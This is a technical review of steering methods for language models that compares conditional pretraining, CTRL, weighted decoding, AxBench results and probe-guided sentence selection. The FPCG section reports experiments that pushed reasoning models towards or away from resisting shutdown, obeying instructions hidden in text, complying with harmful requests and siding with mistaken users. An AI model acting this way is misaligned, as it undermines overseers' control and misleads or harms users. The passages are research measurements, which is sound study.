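The larger model, MANCELLE-3B, has about 3 billion parameters. Castillo and colleagues tested it on 100 concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, with ten instructions for each. A model judge gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for the concept, instruction following and fluency. Quality is the harmonic mean of the instruction-following and fluency scores.

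The baselines were three ordinary models of similar size, controlled in three main ways. Prompting means asking for the concept in words. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added parameters for each concept. A steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations on texts with and without the concept, and it is added to the activations during generation. The table shows each method at the strength that gave its highest concept score.

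| Model | Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Labels from examples | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| MANCELLE-3B | Labels from a description | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Prompting | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| Pythia 2.8B | LoRA | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Steering vector | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Further training with concept prompts | 1.61 | 1.35 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Further training with labels in the prompt | 1.13 | 1.34 |
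| Qwen2.5 3B | Prompting | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LoRA | 1.03 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Steering vector | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Prompting | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| SmolLM3 3B | LoRA | 0.95 | 1.63 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Steering vector | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Pythia is the closest match to MANCELLE-3B, with a similar size and amount of pretraining. MANCELLE-3B had a much stronger steering effect than prompting or LoRA did on Pythia, but its text quality was somewhat lower. The steering vector also reached a high concept score, but only by producing broken text. At its lowest strength above zero, it scored 0.50 for the concept and 1.01 for quality. A second kind of steering vector, based on a classifier, never scored above 0.51 for the concept on any model.

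MANCELLE-3B's trade-off curve is fairly flat. Without steering, it scored 0.27 for the concept and 1.33 for quality. At strength 4 the scores were 0.57 and 1.28, and at strength 6 they were 1.31 and 1.19. Since 6 was the highest strength tested, the model's best result might come at a higher strength.

MANCELLE-3B had no clear advantage over the stronger models on ordinary prompts. Its concept score was about 0.1 points higher than those of prompted Qwen and SmolLM3, which could be due to chance, and its quality score was lower by 0.51 and 0.43 points, respectively. It was pretrained on less than 5% as many tokens, so the result is better evidence about efficient training than about which model a user should choose.

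The most important comparison is with the Pythia model that the researchers trained further on the same steered conversations, with the concept written into the prompt. It scored higher than MANCELLE-3B on both the concept (1.61 to 1.31) and quality (1.35 to 1.19). Castillo and colleagues say the test favoured Pythia because its requests had the same form in training and testing, while MANCELLE-3B trained on labels from finished answers and then had to use labels estimated from examples. That is a fair point, but keeping the same form in training and testing is also an advantage of prompts. An ordinary model could learn strong steering from suitable conversations, without new pretraining or a separate channel.

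A second version of Pythia received some of the 844 labels in its prompt, with a level for each, in the style of SteerLM. It steered about as strongly as MANCELLE-3B did with labels from a description, and its output was of higher quality. The separate channel had a clearer benefit under adversarial prompts designed to cancel the steering, where MANCELLE-3B kept more of its steering than the baselines that steered well.

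The fluency scores deserve some caution. Three people rated 150 answers, and the judge agreed with them exactly on 42% of fluency scores. The judge was much stricter, giving only 1 point to 73 of the 88 answers that people gave the full 2.

### The matched control with 400 million parameters

Pythia differs from MANCELLE-3B in its pretraining data and design, so Castillo and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison. They trained a 412-million-parameter version, MANCELLE-400M, and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same data with the same recipe. MANCELLE-400M used an earlier set of 2,074 labels.

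| Model | Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-400M | Labels from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| MANCELLE-400M | Labels from a description | 1.45 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Control | Prompting | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Control | LoRA | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Control | Steering vector | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

MANCELLE-400M steered far more strongly than prompting or LoRA and lost only a little fluency. A second control, with the same text-writing network as MANCELLE-400M but no encoder, gave nearly the same results as the first control. These results are good evidence that conditional pretraining can give stronger control than methods applied to a finished model of the same size.

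However, the experiment left out the baseline that did best at 3 billion parameters. The control was trained on the steered conversations, but its prompts did not mention the concepts, so it could not learn to follow them. It is therefore unclear whether MANCELLE-400M would beat an ordinary model trained on the same conversations with prompts that did mention the concepts.

### Costs and weaknesses

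To label the data, the researchers had to run every segment through part of Gemma, and the compressed dataset took up 2.7 terabytes. Labelling enough text to train without repetition would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining, so they labelled 54 billion tokens and repeated them for nearly ten passes. This kept labelling to between 5% and 10% of the compute budget.

MANCELLE-3B also did slightly worse than Pythia on general tests, scoring 0.317 overall compared with 0.338. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it answered 35.0% of questions correctly, compared with 38.6% for Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated data, but that cannot be the whole explanation. At 400 million parameters, the control trained on the same data, yet the gap was larger, with MANCELLE-400M scoring 0.154 overall and the control 0.221. Even the second control, with only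 286 million parameters, scored 0.213. The design itself therefore seems to reduce general ability at that size.

The separate channel does not protect against someone who can edit the model's activations. Subtracting a concept's steering vector removed up to 39% of MANCELLE-3B's concept score while the text stayed reasonably fluent. The same edit removed 10% to 65% of the score for methods applied to ordinary models, so MANCELLE-3B was no safer.

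Descriptions also handle negation badly. When the researchers described a concept the text should avoid, the model moved towards it. Reversing the labels for the concept worked much better.

### Which of CTRL's limits remain?

CTRL could express positive sentiment only as a five-star product review. Quark, SteerLM and the good and bad tags largely remove this problem, because a scorer can give the same label to a forum post, a novel and a news article. The label then means whatever the scorer measures, and the scorer's mistakes become mistakes in the labels. Lu and colleagues warn that a model trained on Perspective API's scores inherits that system's social biases.

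CTRL also had no way to adjust the strength of control. SteerLM offers ten levels for each attribute, and MANCELLE-3B has a continuous setting with a measurable trade-off curve. Only for MANCELLE-3B is there good evidence that intermediate settings have intermediate effects on a wide range of concepts.

Models still depend partly on a fixed list of codes. In the 2023 experiment, plain-language commands produced text on a missing topic less than half the time. MANCELLE-3B can approximate a new concept by combining its 844 labels, but it cannot express a distinction that none of them captures.

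Its separate channel and swapped continuations are the most direct answer to CTRL's tendency to follow the prompt instead of the code, but they require pretraining a new model. Dathathri and colleagues raised the same objection to CTRL in 2019. SteerLM and Quark need only fine-tuning, but adding an attribute still requires scoring more text and training again. To control a single attribute in a model that is already trained, using a prompt or a small guide for weighted decoding usually takes less work.

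## The baselines in activation-steering studies (2023 to 2026)

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) compared activation steering with weighted decoding in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and reported that steering reduced toxicity more. But they copied the weighted-decoding results from papers that used other settings, and steering no longer shows the larger reduction when each method is compared with its own uncontrolled model.

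Later studies mostly compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, which usually outperformed simple steering vectors. Few still used CTRL as a baseline. In 2026, a method that reads activations but acts on the text often matched activation steering with less damage to the output.

### How a steering vector works

A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on contrasting texts. Turner and colleagues needed only two short prompts to make one, in a method they called Activation Addition. To make text more affectionate, for example:

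1. The model reads "Love" and then "Hate", and the program records the activations at one chosen layer each time.
2. The program subtracts the second set of activations from the first, which gives the steering vector v.
3. When the model reads the user's prompt, the program multiplies v by a coefficient c and adds it to the activations at the same layer.
4. The remaining layers compute the next token from the changed activations.

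In symbols,

v = h(Love) − h(Hate)

h′ = h + c · v

where h stands for the activations at that layer. The coefficient c is the control strength. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model wrote an insult, and the steered one wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

Activation Addition changes the activations only at the start of the prompt. Many later methods average the difference in activations over a larger set of texts and add the vector at every new token. These methods all reuse a fixed vector, whereas PPLM calculates a new edit for each token.

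Steering at the very end of the network would be a form of weighted decoding. A transformer computes its logits by multiplying the final activation vector by a fixed matrix W. Leaving aside a rescaling step, adding the steering vector there would give

W(h + c · v) = Wh + c · Wv

The last term is the same at every step, so each word would get a fixed bonus or penalty, as with a word list. A vector added at an earlier layer passes through more layers, so its effect on each word depends on the rest of the text. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL towards weddings, the vector worked best at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. At layer 6, over 90% of the texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

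### PREADD, FUDGE and Air-Decoding as baselines

Turner and colleagues compared steering with three weighted-decoding methods. Two of them, FUDGE and Air-Decoding, use trained guides.

The third method needs no separate guide. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, ran the same language model twice at each step, once on the text alone and once with a prefix in front. To reduce toxicity, they used a prefix that encourages it, such as a sentence announcing that the following text is threatening or profane. PREADD scores each word w with the formula of classifier-free guidance, using the prefix as the label:

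log p(w | text) + α · [log p(w | prefix, text) − log p(w | text)]

A negative α steers the output away from whatever the prefix encourages. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.02 without the prefix and 0.08 with it. With α = −1, PREADD multiplies 0.02 by 0.02/0.08, which gives 0.005 before rescaling. A word that is equally likely with and without the prefix keeps its original score. One version, PREADD-S, always uses the same prefix, while the other, PREADD-D, uses the sentence most similar to the prompt from a bank of 1,000 toxic sentences.

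For the toxicity test, Turner and colleagues used random sets of 1,000 prompts from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts. They scored toxicity with Perspective API and used a GPT-3 model to compute perplexity, which the paper calls disfluency. The paper's "relevance" score measures how similar the continuation is to the prompt, not attribute relevance. The table gives the figures and model names from the paper's 2024 revision. OPT is a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

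| Method | Model, as labelled | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance to prompt | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | OPT | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 | New |
| Prompting | OPT | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 | Copied |
| Activation Addition | OPT | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 | New |
| FUDGE | GPT-2 medium | 0.128 | 22.1 | 0.329 | Copied |
| PREADD-S | OPT | 0.134 | 51.7 | 0.290 | Copied |
| PREADD-D | OPT | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.326 | Copied |
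| Air-Decoding | GPT-2 large | 0.185 | 48.3 | Not given | Copied |
| No control | LLaMA 3 8B | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 | New |
| Activation Addition | LLaMA 3 8B | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 | New |

On OPT, steering had 8% lower toxicity than PREADD-D, the next best method, and about a quarter of its perplexity. Most of the perplexity gap comes from differences in how the two studies sampled text and measured perplexity. Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens making up 30% of the probability, and they penalised repeated tokens. Pei and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, except when they tested FUDGE. The two teams also used different versions of GPT-3 to measure perplexity. As a result, OPT without any control had a perplexity of 8.9 in one study and 49.9 in the other. Turner and colleagues disclose these differences at the end of their paper, but the table lists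 all the figures side by side.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Pei and colleagues obtained the FUDGE figures by running FUDGE on OPT, not GPT-2. The relevance of PREADD-D should be 0.284, not 0.326, which is its toxicity on a harder set of prompts and was probably copied by mistake.

Air-Decoding is the only baseline in the table that actually ran on GPT-2, and its figures are for GPT-2 medium. With GPT-2 large, Zhong and colleagues measured a toxicity of 0.216 and a perplexity of 38.86. They also used 203 prompts from a "challenging" part of the collection, where toxic continuations are more likely. Air-Decoding's higher toxicity is therefore almost no evidence of how it compares with steering.

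### Each method against its own uncontrolled model

The studies by Turner and Pei both measured OPT without control, so each method has a matching starting point:

| Method on OPT | Toxicity, before and after | Change | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | 0.134 to 0.112 | −16% | 8.9 to 13.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.152 to 0.128 | −16% | 49.9 to 22.1 |
| PREADD-S | 0.152 to 0.134 | −12% | 49.9 to 51.7 |
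| PREADD-D | 0.152 to 0.122 | −20% | 49.9 to 56.6 |

By this measure, PREADD-D reduced toxicity the most, and steering did about as well as FUDGE. Steering raised perplexity by 55%, compared with 13% for PREADD-D. FUDGE's perplexity fell because it sampled from the 100 most likely tokens, so the drop doesn't indicate better writing. These percentages are only a rough guide, since a method may work differently under different sampling rules, but they don't support the claim that steering controls toxicity better than weighted decoding.

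Steering reduced LLaMA 3's toxicity by only 5%. The unsteered model was already less toxic than every copied baseline, so the low score after steering comes mostly from the newer model.

Weighted decoding has a clearer advantage in the sentiment results. The task was to continue positive film reviews negatively and negative ones positively. For positive reviews, uncontrolled OPT switched sentiment at nearly the same rate in both studies (17.5% and 16.8%). Steering raised the rate to 43.2%, FUDGE to 53.2% and PREADD-S to 63.1%. Turner and colleagues write that the only method to beat steering at turning positive reviews negative produced much less fluent text. This is true of PREADD-S, which had a perplexity of 68.4 compared with 24.2 for steering. But FUDGE also beat steering on OPT, with a perplexity of 25.1, though its sampling rule helped it there.

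In the other direction, Turner and colleagues report a record success rate of 66.9% for steering, but on LLaMA 3. On OPT, steering reached 56.4% and PREADD-S 62.4%. The corresponding uncontrolled rates were 44.5% and 14.1%, a gap that Turner and colleagues could not explain after trying the earlier study's settings. The two studies' different sentiment classifiers may explain part of it.

The prompting baseline was also weak. The prompt included an instruction not to write toxic text, but OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, and this one raised toxicity from 0.152 to 0.200. Such a model may predict toxic text after a prompt that mentions it, instead of following the instruction.

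### Prompting takes over from CTRL

Instruction-tuned models, which developers train on requests paired with suitable answers, made prompting a much stronger competitor. Ashok and Póczos tested this in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024), using open models of roughly 7 billion parameters, such as Mistral. They appended a plain request, such as to make the output positive, without trying to improve its wording. Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 10, and most tasks had 50 texts per method.

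| Method | Model | Non-toxic | Fluency | Positive | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Mistral | 6.48 | 7.49 | 7.26 | 7.60 |
| DExperts | Mistral | 7.22 | 7.15 | 7.39 | 6.84 |
| Air-Decoding | Mistral | 6.57 | 6.92 | 7.02 | 6.63 |
| FUDGE | Mistral Instruct | 7.35 | 7.61 | 7.49 | 7.10 |
| Prompting | Mistral Instruct | 7.86 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 7.44 |
| Human writer | None | 7.92 | 7.54 | 8.04 | 7.48 |

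Each fluency column applies to the attribute on its left. Prompting did about as well as the human writer, who was one of the researchers. The margins of error were 0.43 for toxicity and 0.51 for sentiment, so each task alone gives moderate evidence that prompting beats FUDGE on the same model. But prompting also led on most of the other tasks. It was less reliable for structural requests, such as writing exactly ten words, which people can meet almost perfectly.

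These results help to explain why researchers stopped using CTRL as a baseline. Instruction tuning works much like CTRL's training, but its labels are sentences, so users can ask for attributes that nobody listed in advance. For example, they can ask for text about the Golden Gate Bridge, a concept for which CTRL has no code.

Control learned in training is also tied to the trained model, as An and colleagues point out. Comparing CTRL with a steered LLaMA 3 would mix the effect of control codes with five years of progress in language models. To avoid this, researchers have to train a new model with codes, as Castillo and colleagues did in 2026. A prompt, however, works on the same model that they are steering.

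### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced *AXBENCH*, a large test with prompting and fine-tuning as the main baselines. They steered instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features.

Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote those, and the Gemma model being steered wrote the rest. Steering methods then had to add the concept to the model's answers to ordinary instructions. The overall score, from 0 to 2, combines a model judge's ratings for the concept, instruction following and fluency.

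Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method. They used five instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and five others to measure the result, so a method could not score higher through a lucky choice of strength on the test instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt about the concept, and there was no strength to tune.

| Method | What it does | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
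|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Averages activations and subtracts | 0.24 | 0.24 |
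| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of one feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

These scores are averages over the two layers, and the full fine-tuning score covers only 20 concepts per layer. Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, but ordinary steering vectors did not improve. For every steering method, raising the strength made answers follow the instruction less well. At the earlier layers, too much strength also lowered the concept score.

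Wu and colleagues conclude that steering performs far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, and this holds for the usual steering vectors. But LoReFT, which they count as fine-tuning, also works by changing activations, and *UniSteer* (2026) lists it among activation-steering baselines. LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model and beat LoRA on both models. The poor results for difference-in-means vectors may therefore come from how researchers find the vector rather than from changing activations.

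AxBench does not include weighted decoding, so it does not show how a trained guide such as FUDGE would compare with the methods it tests.

### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted the weak result for sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that many features had unsuitable descriptions. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with it will produce the wrong concept however well the method works.

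They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept only features that also passed a check on their likely effect on the output, then took the 50 best matches. They tuned the steering strength for each and scored Gemma 2 9B's answers on AxBench's three criteria.

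On several forums, steering with these features scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench but still below prompting. The gap on the concept score alone mostly closed, which is good evidence that the new labels describe what the features do.

The experiment is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved as well. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected features that were likely to steer well, whereas the original test started from a sample of published features. Their experiment shows only that well-chosen features can come close to one simple baseline, not that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", which is the claim in the paper's title.

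Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to judge an interpretability tool by a comparison with prompting alone. But prompting is the right baseline for someone who only wants text about baseball, since that training is already done.

### Fifty behaviours and an unclear average

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer, using vectors from 200 contrasting examples per behaviour. The prompting baselines told Llama or a GPT-4 model which persona to adopt. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100.

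| Behaviour | Steering | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The scores in the table measure how strongly the behaviour appeared. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general tendency but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. Steering scored lower than prompting on mean coherence (49.3, compared with about 88) and on relevance to the question (44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines).

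These last figures may overstate how much steering reduces coherence, because they may include strengths that nobody would use. Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that coherence approached zero at the high end. They describe the averages as covering "all trials", without saying which coefficients those trials used. If coherence were 85 in the half of the trials with lower strengths and 14 in the other half, the mean would be 49.5. Prompting had no strength setting, so excessive strengths could not lower its average.

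In the test of different steering strengths, behaviour scores for personality traits peaked lower than those for persona types and declined sooner. In the comparison with prompting, however, personality traits scored 90.8 and persona types 67.1. An average over all strengths would be unlikely to reach 90.8 if the scores declined early, so the two sets of results probably come from different settings. The study is reasonable evidence that steering suits some behaviours better than others, but the 39-point coherence gap should not be taken as the coherence lost by steering at a well-chosen strength.

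### Choosing sentences with a probe

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, used activations to decide what to do, but did not change them. Their method, Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG), works one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
2. A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's activations at the end of each candidate. It predicts how likely the finished answer is to show a given behaviour.
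3. The program keeps the candidate with the highest prediction, or the lowest if the aim is to avoid the behaviour, and repeats the process.

Like FPCG, FUDGE predicts the attribute of the finished text, but it does so for every candidate token. FPCG can be seen as its sentence-level counterpart, with a guide that takes the main model's activations as input. To train the probe, Kortukov and colleagues cut existing answers off after each sentence, had the model complete each truncated answer at least ten times, and recorded how often the behaviour occurred.

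Choosing among ten samples limits the damage to fluency because the chance of choosing a particular sentence is at most ten times the chance that the model would write it in one attempt. A sentence that the model would write once in 10,000 attempts can therefore appear at most once in 1,000, whereas a steering vector puts no such limit on the increase.

The experiments covered six behaviours in four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Three behaviours involved a choice between two options, such as a small reward now or a larger one later. The others were complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a text, and siding with users who were in the wrong. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, FPCG lowered the rate of preferring the immediate reward from 46.2% to 5.1% when applied in one direction and raised it to 88.9% in the other.

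For comparison, Kortukov and colleagues steered the same models with difference-in-means vectors. They measured damage by perplexity and by the share of answers without a readable choice or verdict. With the DeepSeek model, steering vectors raised perplexity in 9 of 12 cases, while FPCG raised it in one.

FPCG did not always give stronger control:

- **DeepSeek, 8B:** According to the main text, FPCG was slightly weaker on harmful requests and on siding with the user. The appendix says that it was better on all six behaviours.
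- **Qwen3, 14B:** It was weaker on survival instinct, a test of whether the model resists being shut down, and better on the other five behaviours.
- **gpt-oss, 20B:** Steering vectors were stronger on three behaviours. On the other three they broke almost every answer, while FPCG still worked.
- **QwQ, 32B:** Steering vectors were usually stronger, but failed completely on survival instinct. FPCG moved that behaviour from 41.0% to 19.7% or 70.0%.

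FPCG also produced faulty output in a few cases. The share of unusable answers was 15% when it pushed the DeepSeek model to side with the user and 18% when it pushed gpt-oss to seek wealth.

These results count against a general claim that it is better to intervene on activations than on text. Activations can be informative about where an answer is heading, and a program can use that information to choose among sentences the model proposes. But this works poorly when the model rarely proposes a suitable sentence, which may be why steering vectors were often stronger on QwQ.

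Kortukov and colleagues also trained the probe on unfinished answers but built the steering vectors from final answers, so the two methods differed both in where their information came from and in where they acted. In a separate test, a probe trained only on final answers was much worse at predicting behaviour from earlier sentences. The steering vectors may therefore have failed partly because they came from the wrong part of the answer. Steering with a vector from the better probe would help to separate the effects of these two differences.

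### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether one control method is better than another, researchers need to hold the rest of the system constant:

- **One base model.** Every method should control the same model, so that a newer model's lower toxicity does not count as a success for the method.
- **Tuned strength for every method.** Researchers should choose each setting on separate prompts, with a similar amount of searching for each method.
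- **Full trade-off curves.** Results at a single strength are not enough.
- **Equal sampling and selection.** All methods should use the same sampling rule. If one method keeps the best of ten texts, the others should too.
- **Equal data and compute.** A method may do better because it had more labelled examples or more attempts. *UniSteer* gave all its activation-steering baselines the same mixture of data.
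- **Attributes that each method can express.** A test of arbitrary concepts would exclude CTRL, and a test of facts about Marie Curie puts steering vectors at a disadvantage.

A test of a control method has to measure the attribute the method is meant to control. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, then changed which letter stood for which answer. The vectors shifted the scores more for the original letters than for the answers those letters had stood for. A good result in the original format could therefore come from a preference for a letter.

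The FPCG study meets some of these conditions, since both methods controlled the same models and could express all six behaviours. The tuning was less even. Kortukov and colleagues tried only three strengths in each direction for steering vectors, and even the weakest added a vector half as long as the model's average activation. On gpt-oss, where steering broke almost every answer for three behaviours, a smaller vector might have worked.

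The study also reports steering vectors at a range of strengths but FPCG mainly at a single setting of ten candidates. In further tests on two models, the researchers varied that number and found that even two candidates gave useful control. For DeepSeek, they compared FPCG with the strongest vector that made fewer than 10% of answers unusable. They did not apply this limit to FPCG, which exceeded it in the 15% case.

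The methods differed most in data and compute. Labelling the probe's training data for the DeepSeek model took 6 to 24 hours on a graphics processor for each behaviour, because the model had to complete many unfinished answers. The steering vectors needed only averages over existing answers. When producing text, FPCG generated ten sentences for each one it kept, while the steered model generated one.

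A fairer test would also generate ten candidates from the steered model and use the same probe to choose among them. Ranking made a large difference to the results of activation edits in the PPLM study, so applying the same selection step to both methods could change which one performs better.
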